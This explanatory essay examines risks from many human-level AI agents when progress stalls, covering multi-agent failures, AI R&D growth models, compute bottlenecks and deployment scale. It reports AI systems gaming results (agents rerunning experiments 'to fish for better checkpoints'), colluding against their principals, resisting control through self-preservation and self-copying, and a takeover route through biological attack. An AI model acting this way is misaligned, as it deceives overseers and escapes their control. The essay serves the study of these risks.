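# Risks of a world with many human-level AI systems and no intelligence explosion

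## The scenario and where it comes from

Much of the literature on the dangers of artificial intelligence is about one AI system that becomes far more capable than any human. AI might instead reach roughly the ability of a capable person and then stop getting much better, while companies keep selling copies of it to anyone who will pay. Since no system would be far more capable than people, harm would have to come from what very many ordinary systems do to one another and to people, and from how much people come to depend on them.

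The scenario has three premises.

1. Developers build human-level AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a capable person, better at some tasks and worse at others. An example would be a system that can hold down an accountant's job, quicker than the accountant at reconciling ledgers and slower to notice that a client is lying.
2. Progress then stalls. A stall is a long period in which the best AI systems stop improving or improve slowly, much as airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.
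3. Companies sell many copies all over the world for different purposes. The same product works for a hospital, for the insurer that disputes the hospital's bills, and for a fraudster who cheats both.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, if a government seized the only human-level system and kept it for itself, the premise about sales would be false, but the others could still be true. The premise of a stall would fail most dramatically in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI ever faster until it far exceeds human ability. If AI took twelve months to design its first successor, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, all the generations would arrive within two years, however many there were.

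### How the idea arose

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and fifty years later people still usually had one in mind when they talked about long-term danger from AI. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna complained that sceptics would call the explosion science fiction and conclude that there was not much to worry about. Krakovna thought an explosion fairly likely, but held that general AI would threaten humanity's survival even if someone could show that explosions were impossible.

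The essay gives six reasons for this. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, quickly. Advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their final goal. They would do what their makers asked for rather than what they wanted, as when an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required signal from nearby computers. Human values are hard to write down in code. A system that understood those values perfectly might still not adopt them. And a system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines. Krakovna answered the objection that slow progress would leave people in control by arguing that governments and universities are slow too, and might not keep up with a change that took months or even years.

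These are mostly reasons to fear a particular system with the wrong goals, and they would apply even if there were only one such system on Earth. The point about incentives is also a reason to doubt that progress would stall, since Krakovna expected developers to keep improving AI until they reached physical limits, probably well above human ability in many respects. The essay therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion but still includes steady progress.

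*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, took the argument further by asking how an AI might gain control of the world before it was very good at building better AI. Most of the post also considers a single powerful system. The scenario with many systems came from a commenter, Yosarian2, who pointed out that there would probably be no single ruling AI without an explosion. If someone built an AI that was "human-ish on average" and progress then slowed or stalled, people would most likely create many such AIs and sell them for different purposes all over the world. Humans and many different AIs would then be dealing with each other. Yosarian2 thought this could bring its own risks, which people would probably have to handle differently.

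Mennen accepted the point at once, called it "an important oversight on my part", and added a note to the post, presumably the current closing paragraph. The note is narrower than Yosarian2's comment. Mennen writes that without an explosion AIs would gain the upper hand slowly, so several of them, possibly many, might come to dominate humans without dominating one another. Humanity still loses to power-seeking AI systems in this scenario, whereas Yosarian2 had described something closer to a market, in which nobody has to be trying to take over the world.

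In a second comment, Yosarian2 added that humans might become more capable too. If AI could not rapidly improve itself, brain-computer interfaces and other ways of augmenting human intelligence would have time to make a difference, and teams of humans and AIs might stay competitive with AIs alone for a good while.

Yosarian2 made this point in a few sentences on a forum, without naming a particular risk or explaining why the ordinary ways of handling risk would fall short. Others doubt that they would fall short. In another forum discussion, *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead ...* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), one participant complained that people who give up the idea of an intelligence explosion fall back on a list of small problems, not very different from those of other technologies, which society can deal with in normal ways. That participant offered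 no more argument than Yosarian2 did. Settling the question requires looking at the mechanisms one by one.

### One power or many

Yosarian2 said that a stall would probably rule out a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. Possible examples are a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The opposite is a multipolar world, such as today's system of states, in which many actors hold power and none controls the rest.

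The usual route from AI to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, gives the example of an AI that need not surpass humans in general, only be better at biological attack than humanity is at defence and competent enough at logistics to run drone factories and take over abandoned facilities afterwards. Much public talk about an "AI race" assumes that the first developer of general AI will get such a lead and keep it forever, or that the first such system will kill everybody. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls this pair of beliefs "AI monotheism". A long stall makes AI monotheism harder to believe, because others have time to catch up with a leader who has stopped advancing.

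War or treaty could still produce a singleton, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would form eventually. He would also count all advanced individuals as one agency if they came to hold the same values. By that standard, a billion copies of one AI, running on a billion computers and all pursuing the same goal, might be a singleton. Yosarian2's world stays multipolar less because there are many copies than because they work for different customers.

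Bostrom finds a serious fault both in a world run by a singleton and in a world of many independent powers. A singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that may be insoluble among many independent powers. But if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, whereas one state among many that ruins itself loses people to its neighbours and may eventually copy them. The stalled world has this protection but no singleton to solve its coordination problems.

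### Agents, principals and shared models

The systems that matter most here are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools as well as text. For example, an agent might compare trains, book one and pay for it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case the traveller. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and principals intend. If the traveller asks for the cheapest journey and the agent books one with a nine-hour overnight wait, the agent is poorly aligned, even though it followed the instruction literally.

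The traveller's agent runs on a base model, a trained model that underlies many separate agents or products. The railway's ticketing agent may run on the same one. Sharing a base model can lead to correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause. For example, a flaw in one base model could lead every agent that relies on it to misread the same date on the same morning.

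Harm can also come without any breakdown, through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their part in them. For example, AI agents might take over drafting a town's budget, writing its local news and running most of its businesses. Each handover would save money, but after twenty years voters might still be electing a council that no longer understands what it signs.

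### What "human-level" means in December 2026

"Human-level" has always been a loose term, and it fits present systems badly because they are far above human ability at some tasks and well below it at others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as intelligent as people across many different kinds of mental work. This definition can easily be read as a single threshold that AI will one day cross.

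On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians put it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

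Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for running experiments, and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses in the design, the agents added caveats and carried on as before.

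Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. However, repeating one task with a different company's model produced a similar result, and other tests gave broadly similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and project planning, and judged the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The two best models averaged 65%.

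One plausible explanation is that a proof-checker can give a definite verdict on every step, while nothing can do the same for whether a line of research is worth another week. An average over such an uneven profile is not very informative, because the scenario depends on which tasks AI does well. AI has to be good at work that people pay for if it is to sell in large numbers, but it has to be good at AI research, including the open-ended part, to set off an intelligence explosion. A system that is strong at the first and weak at the second could become widespread without leading quickly to something much more capable. It is unclear whether the weakness will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the latest evidence from inside Anthropic as showing a large speed-up already, while Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, remains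 sceptical about self-improvement.

### Three ways for agents to go wrong together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether anyone wants them to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together well. In the clearest case the agents have identical goals, meaning that they win or lose as a team rather than each wanting the same prize for itself. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment with two language models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The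 experiment shows that two competent drivers can block a street when their conventions differ, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen on real roads, because the conventions were bound to clash.

Conflict occurs when agents with opposed goals harm each other or bystanders in pursuing those goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome between parties with partly different interests that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This definition covers both wars and the overfishing of a lake. One of their milder examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

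Agents collude when they cooperate in a way that harms others or that their principals did not want. The standard case is a group of firms that keep prices high together. AI systems can collude without intending to, since a pricing program can learn that not competing is more profitable.

All of these can happen among three agents that follow their instructions. For example, two cafés might each have an agent that buys coffee, and a roaster might have an agent that sells it. A sack costs the roaster $200 and is worth $300 to either café.

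The two cafés are sharing a stall at Saturday's street fair and need one sack of coffee between them. Each owner tells an agent to make sure there is coffee. Both agents check, see no order, and buy a sack. This is miscoordination, because everybody wanted the same thing but the cafés still ended up with a sack they don't need.

On Monday, one café needs a sack of coffee for itself. The café's owner and the roaster have each told their agents to drive a hard bargain. The café's agent offers at most $220, the roaster's agent demands at least $280, and neither moves before the deadline. This conflict cost the two sides a combined $100 in possible gains, since any price between $200 and $300 would have left both better off.

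Later the roaster begins to auction one spare sack a week. If both cafés bid, the price climbs to about $300 and the winner gains nothing. The two buying agents, told to keep costs down over the year, start taking turns, with one bidding $200 while the other stays out. This is collusion, though neither owner asked for it. Each café gains $100 every second week, and the roaster receives about $100 less every week.

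Someone who tested any one of these agents alone would see an obedient assistant. But the failures need different remedies. A shared order book would have prevented the wasted sack, but it would also have made it easier for the buying agents to take turns. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, while greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. If models stopped improving, their abilities would no longer drive either trend. People would then have to fix any remaining miscoordination with conventions and shared protocols, because they couldn't rely on more capable agents to do it.

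## What could stop progress near human level

Models could stop improving because further progress became too hard or too expensive, or because developers agreed to hold back. The main reason to doubt that either would happen is the feedback loop of AI building better AI, which is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Whether that loop would speed up or fade depends on a few quantities that economists have tried to measure.

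### The feedback loop as a model

Let A stand for the level of AI software, such as how much useful work a developer can get from a fixed stock of chips. Let E stand for research effort, roughly the number of researchers, with better and faster ones counting for more. Economists who study innovation often use a model of this form:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × E^m

Here c is a constant, and the exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth the same researchers can achieve. The exponent m measures how much extra effort helps. If m is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. If m is lower, growth rises by less than that because some of the extra researchers are repeating each other's work or waiting for each other's results.

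As long as humans do the research, growth fades unless developers keep hiring. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(m − b). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if m/b is above 1. If m/b is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can make up for it.

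Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, averages from Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Taken literally, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that m/b must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how far off those limits are.

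With m = 0.7 and b = 1, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take more than eleven years, and the tenth alone takes 29 months. Progress never stops, but customers would have less and less reason to buy each new version.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of m/b run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90% intervals reach below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. AI software improved while developers were also buying more chips, so the estimates may credit research with gains that came from computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big models but fairly small ones in small models. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting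 those would raise the ratio. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work turned out to matter.

The equation may also have the wrong form. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a version in which AI researchers do the most easily divided work first, so the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double it.

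### The compute bottleneck

The basic model leaves out compute, the computing power that researchers need for testing their ideas. If the AI workforce doubled overnight, it would still have to share the same chips. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the labour, human or AI. A simple way to make each depend on the other is

E = 2KL / (K + L)

When K and L are both 1, effort is 1. If K stays at 1, multiplying labour by 9 raises effort to 1.8, and multiplying it by 99 raises effort to 1.98. No amount of labour can raise it past 2, just as a restaurant with one oven can't serve unlimited dinners by hiring more cooks.

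This bottleneck is enough to break the feedback loop. In a calculation using the exponents from Chan and colleagues' example, K and L start at 1, and labour grows with A while compute stays fixed. After the first doubling of A, the growth rate is about 26% lower than at the start. Without the bottleneck, it would be 31% higher. The ratio m/b is 1.39 in both cases.

In the family of formulas this one belongs to, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the formula above. The scarce input caps research effort whenever the elasticity is below 1, while enough labour can make up for missing compute when it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that with an elasticity below 1, software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas became easier to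 find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of humans could have set off the explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, so they could infer the elasticity from the size of the response. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that chips can easily replace people. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

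Both answers come from the same 27 observations. Raw compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, which looks like replacing people with chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Measured this way, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

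It is hard to put much trust in either elasticity estimate until someone publishes better data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may separate research from training differently.

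How much the supply of chips limits progress depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI systems might learn to do it better. If they could reliably test ideas at a thousandth of full size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests. But if important ideas can only be shown to work at full size, the supply of chips would still limit how many can be tested.

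Other scarce inputs can have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of required tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run adds labour for the other tasks, but the human tasks still limit the overall pace. If people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. Research can exceed that limit only if AI becomes able to do more of the human tasks.

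Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI is very good at improving one part of model training and poor at improving another. If two necessary processes cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then hardly falls further. A stall could therefore come straight after a burst of progress, when many people would be expecting an intelligence explosion.

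However, a compute bottleneck would cause a long stall only if growth in compute also slowed. The argument holds compute (K) fixed, which is reasonable over a few months but not over ten years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the formula above, doubling both compute and labour doubles research effort, so software could keep improving without an intelligence explosion for as long as chip factories and power stations kept up. Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of power or capital could slow compute growth, although AI that earns money also helps to pay for more chips.

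### Is there anything special about human level?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs very good evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in chess ratings. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places Thorstad among critics who see poor support for the premises about accelerating growth or about what extra intelligence would achieve in practice.

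Several of these points correspond to quantities in the growth model. Harder ideas mean a larger b, and a slow step means an elasticity below 1. Computer chips are a well-documented case of ideas getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving throughout, because the industry kept hiring. Thorstad's argument is therefore a stronger case against an explosion than for a stall.

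The usual reply is that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at human level in particular. *The Problem* (2025) makes this argument; it is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, while a data centre has neither limit. Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the best human players.

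This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human ability is a natural maximum. It doesn't answer Thorstad, whose argument requires only that growth slow down somewhere. But it does mean that a stall near human level would be something of a coincidence, unless its cause were connected to people.

A shortage of training data is one plausible reason progress could stop near human level. Language models have learned mostly from human writing and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and they note that people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system that is better than they are. Mathematics and coding can avoid this problem because a model can make its own attempts and a program can check them. In biology, feedback is slower and costs more. AI might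 therefore far surpass people where a machine can check the answers, but level off near the ability of a good professional where a person has to judge them. The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for such a split, since "narrow" abilities that help with AI research can accelerate while the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not.

### What AI could do in AI research in late 2026

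Progress showed no sign of stalling in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours. Progress may still have been getting harder, since the chips and staff that went into it were also growing several-fold a year, but increasing those inputs was clearly still improving the models.

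The gains were uneven, as the argument about data would predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

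OpenAI's own records show a similar pattern. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, points out that they failed three quarters of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If the remaining failures are concentrated in work that research can't do without, the 46% average overstates how useful the agents are for research.

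In the test described earlier, Owen and Bye gave each AI agent 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to try to match a recent human training method. When their ideas failed, both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one wrote that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't fully match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. This was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that a model from a year earlier would have done far worse. But if AI workers exaggerate their results, humans have to check them, and that checking becomes one of the slow steps that hold up the rest of the research.

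METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a broader measure. The evaluators had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

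This is the best evidence against a stall in the near future, though a doubling is hard to interpret. It could be the start of an explosion. But a doubling is also about the most that the formula 2KL/(K + L) allows at fixed compute, so a loop near its limit could look the same for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but the figure had been rising. By this estimate, an explosion was not under way, but it might not take much to start one. They describe the calculation as rough, and they published it in September, before METR's assessment. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute also says that progress could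 slow down as well as speed up.

### A stall by agreement

Developers might also stop on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported the proposal and the pair's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal changed OpenAI's emphasis more than it reversed its position. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had set out plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but added that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue.

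Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a minimum perplexity.

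Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A laboratory could train a model for months on programming problems and make it much better at programming without changing its perplexity, so progress would appear to have stalled.

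An agreed stall would also be less stable than a technical one, because every laboratory would know how to build a better model and would have to wonder whether the others were keeping their promise not to. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities may increase within a given period and prepare ways to verify compliance. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

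Altman and Brockman's limits would apply to AI that already exceeds human ability, and would end once the safeguards were good enough. Such a pause might last years or a few months. Meanwhile, developers could run more copies of the current model on chips they would otherwise have needed for the next one.

### Stalls that are only partial

Public models could stop improving even if companies had better ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

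If AI companies kept their best systems to themselves, the rest of the world would see a stall whether or not progress had stopped. The feedback loop can continue without customers as long as AI does research inside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. If the stall were only apparent, the leading company might be pulling away from its rivals and could end up with a decisive strategic advantage, which a real stall makes less likely.

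A laboratory that hides its best model instead of selling it gives up revenue that could buy chips, and risks losing customers to a competitor that does sell. A lead would be easiest to hide if the laboratories had agreed not to release stronger models, or if a government were funding the laboratory.

Progress can also stall only partially, with groups of agents continuing to improve after individual models have stopped. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no agent in the group is generally intelligent alone. The paper proposes safeguards for such groups.

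Suppose a job has three steps and there are three agents, each of which gets a different step right 90% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. Each agent working alone finishes 22.5% of jobs correctly. If each does only the step it is good at, together they finish 73% correctly, which makes them more than three times as reliable without anyone training a better model. People might take years to find good ways of dividing work among agents, so the agents' combined ability could keep rising long into a stall in model progress.

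The example assumes that some agent is good at each step, and that the agents pass work to one another without mistakes. If all three were poor at the same step, the group could do no better than 50%, however it divided the other steps. Agents that run on the same base model probably share many weaknesses. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If models lack the judgement to choose a worthwhile problem, adding more of them may not supply it.

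## Copying, falling prices and the spread to every kind of buyer

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Once training ends, developers can use the same chips to run copies, so a company that builds one human-level AI can almost immediately have as many as its hardware can run. It can add another AI accountant whenever it has spare computing capacity, without the more than twenty years it takes to raise and educate a human one.

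### How many copies

The best-known calculation is in Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which draws on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. If training takes 10^30 operations spread over a year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the hardware has to perform about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second. If running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the same hardware can then run roughly 300 million copies at once. Karnofsky compares this to something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A developer that did the same training in three months would need four times as many chips, and could then run more than a billion copies.

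Karnofsky picked these figures to illustrate an AI that arrives around 2036, and they aren't Cotra's central estimates. A tenfold change in either figure changes the answer tenfold.

Recent training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. Hardware that did this much work in a year could run only about 160,000 copies at 10^14 operations a second each.

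But nobody knows how many operations a second a human-level AI needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number of workers from output instead. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million people. On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would make the same output equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

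These count as workers only for tasks the AI can already do. Seven million digital workers can't replace seven million accountants if they don't notice when a client is lying. But the estimate's order of magnitude is probably reasonable. Chan and colleagues expect that one developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that hardware of about 2027 will run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

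Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, compares 8 million AI workers with about a billion human knowledge workers, so AI would add less than 1% to that workforce even if it could do all of the same work. But the number of AI workers could grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that running a model becomes about ten times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running models grows at least 2.5-fold. Together, these would multiply the number of copies by about 25 each year.

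A stall might end the efficiency gains too, since they also come from research. Even without those gains, if the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 7 million digital workers would become about 680 million in five years without anyone training a better model.

### One model, many products

Few buyers want a model on its own. To turn it into a product, a company writes instructions for it, such as "answer tenants politely and never promise a repair date" for a letting agency's assistant. The company also connects the model to tools such as a calendar or a payment system, and may give it a memory of earlier conversations. A small firm can do all this in an afternoon because the model itself doesn't change. A company with more money can also train the model further on examples from its own trade, which produces a slightly different model.

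The letting agency's assistant and the agent that helps tenants sue letting agencies may therefore be the same model with different instructions and the same blind spots.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 agents on the market and found that most run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so a programmer can build a connection once and use it with many agents. Eight of the 13 platforms for businesses let customers assemble agents in a visual editor.

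Products can also mix models. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 59% of deployed agents coordinate more than one. Some teams keep old models running because a new one would break the instructions and tests they had fitted to the old one. A stall would remove this problem, because a business could build on one model and expect it to remain competitive for years. That would give it a good reason to build more.

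So far, agents do most of their work in software development. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools made for agents, cites evidence that programming accounts for 58% of the tokens on one model marketplace. It also cites a small survey in which 44% of practitioners reported using agents in finance and banking and 17% in legal compliance. People in richer countries use AI more, so the sale of AI "all over the world" is still partly a forecast.

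### Services or agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would arrive as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than as general agents. One of his examples is a translation system that could be far better than any human without having goals about anything else. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could become as general as anyone liked without containing a general agent. Drexler thought that general agents would offer no compelling extra value, and that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

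A translation service takes a contract in Portuguese, returns it in English and stops. An agent told to get the contract signed might translate it, write to the other side, and agree to a later delivery date when the other side's agent objects. Most ways AI systems could harm one another require them to deal with one another, so a world of Drexler's services would be safer than a world of agents.

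The market has since moved towards agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that until August 2025 the company's average worker used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, its agent. Every department, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses Codex as its main AI tool. By May 2026, about 81% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one job that would take a person more than half an hour. OpenAI is describing its own product, and its staff are not typical office workers.

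Drexler may still be right that many customers want AI for specific tasks. A business that buys an agent to chase unpaid invoices has little need for it to advise on company strategy too, and can limit the agent's tools and spending. But limits on each product don't stop people from combining products, or from buying a harmless service for a harmful purpose. Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, and said researchers needed to study how to keep combined services from behaving like an agent.

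### A few suppliers and their followers

A small number of companies supply most of this market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of American businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Ramp handles company spending, so its data shows actual payments, but only by its own customers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17 of 20 detailed case studies used closed models, which customers can access only through the seller.

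The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used open models, and it thinks the true share is lower because it counted every customer of platforms that also sell closed models. Yet Tunguz, an investor, reports that open-weight models produced 69% of the tokens he could classify on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch between models. These figures can both be right because Ramp counts businesses and Tunguz counts tokens, and the few developers who use OpenRouter may buy cheap tokens in bulk. Neither figure includes people who download a model and run it at home.

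Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not.

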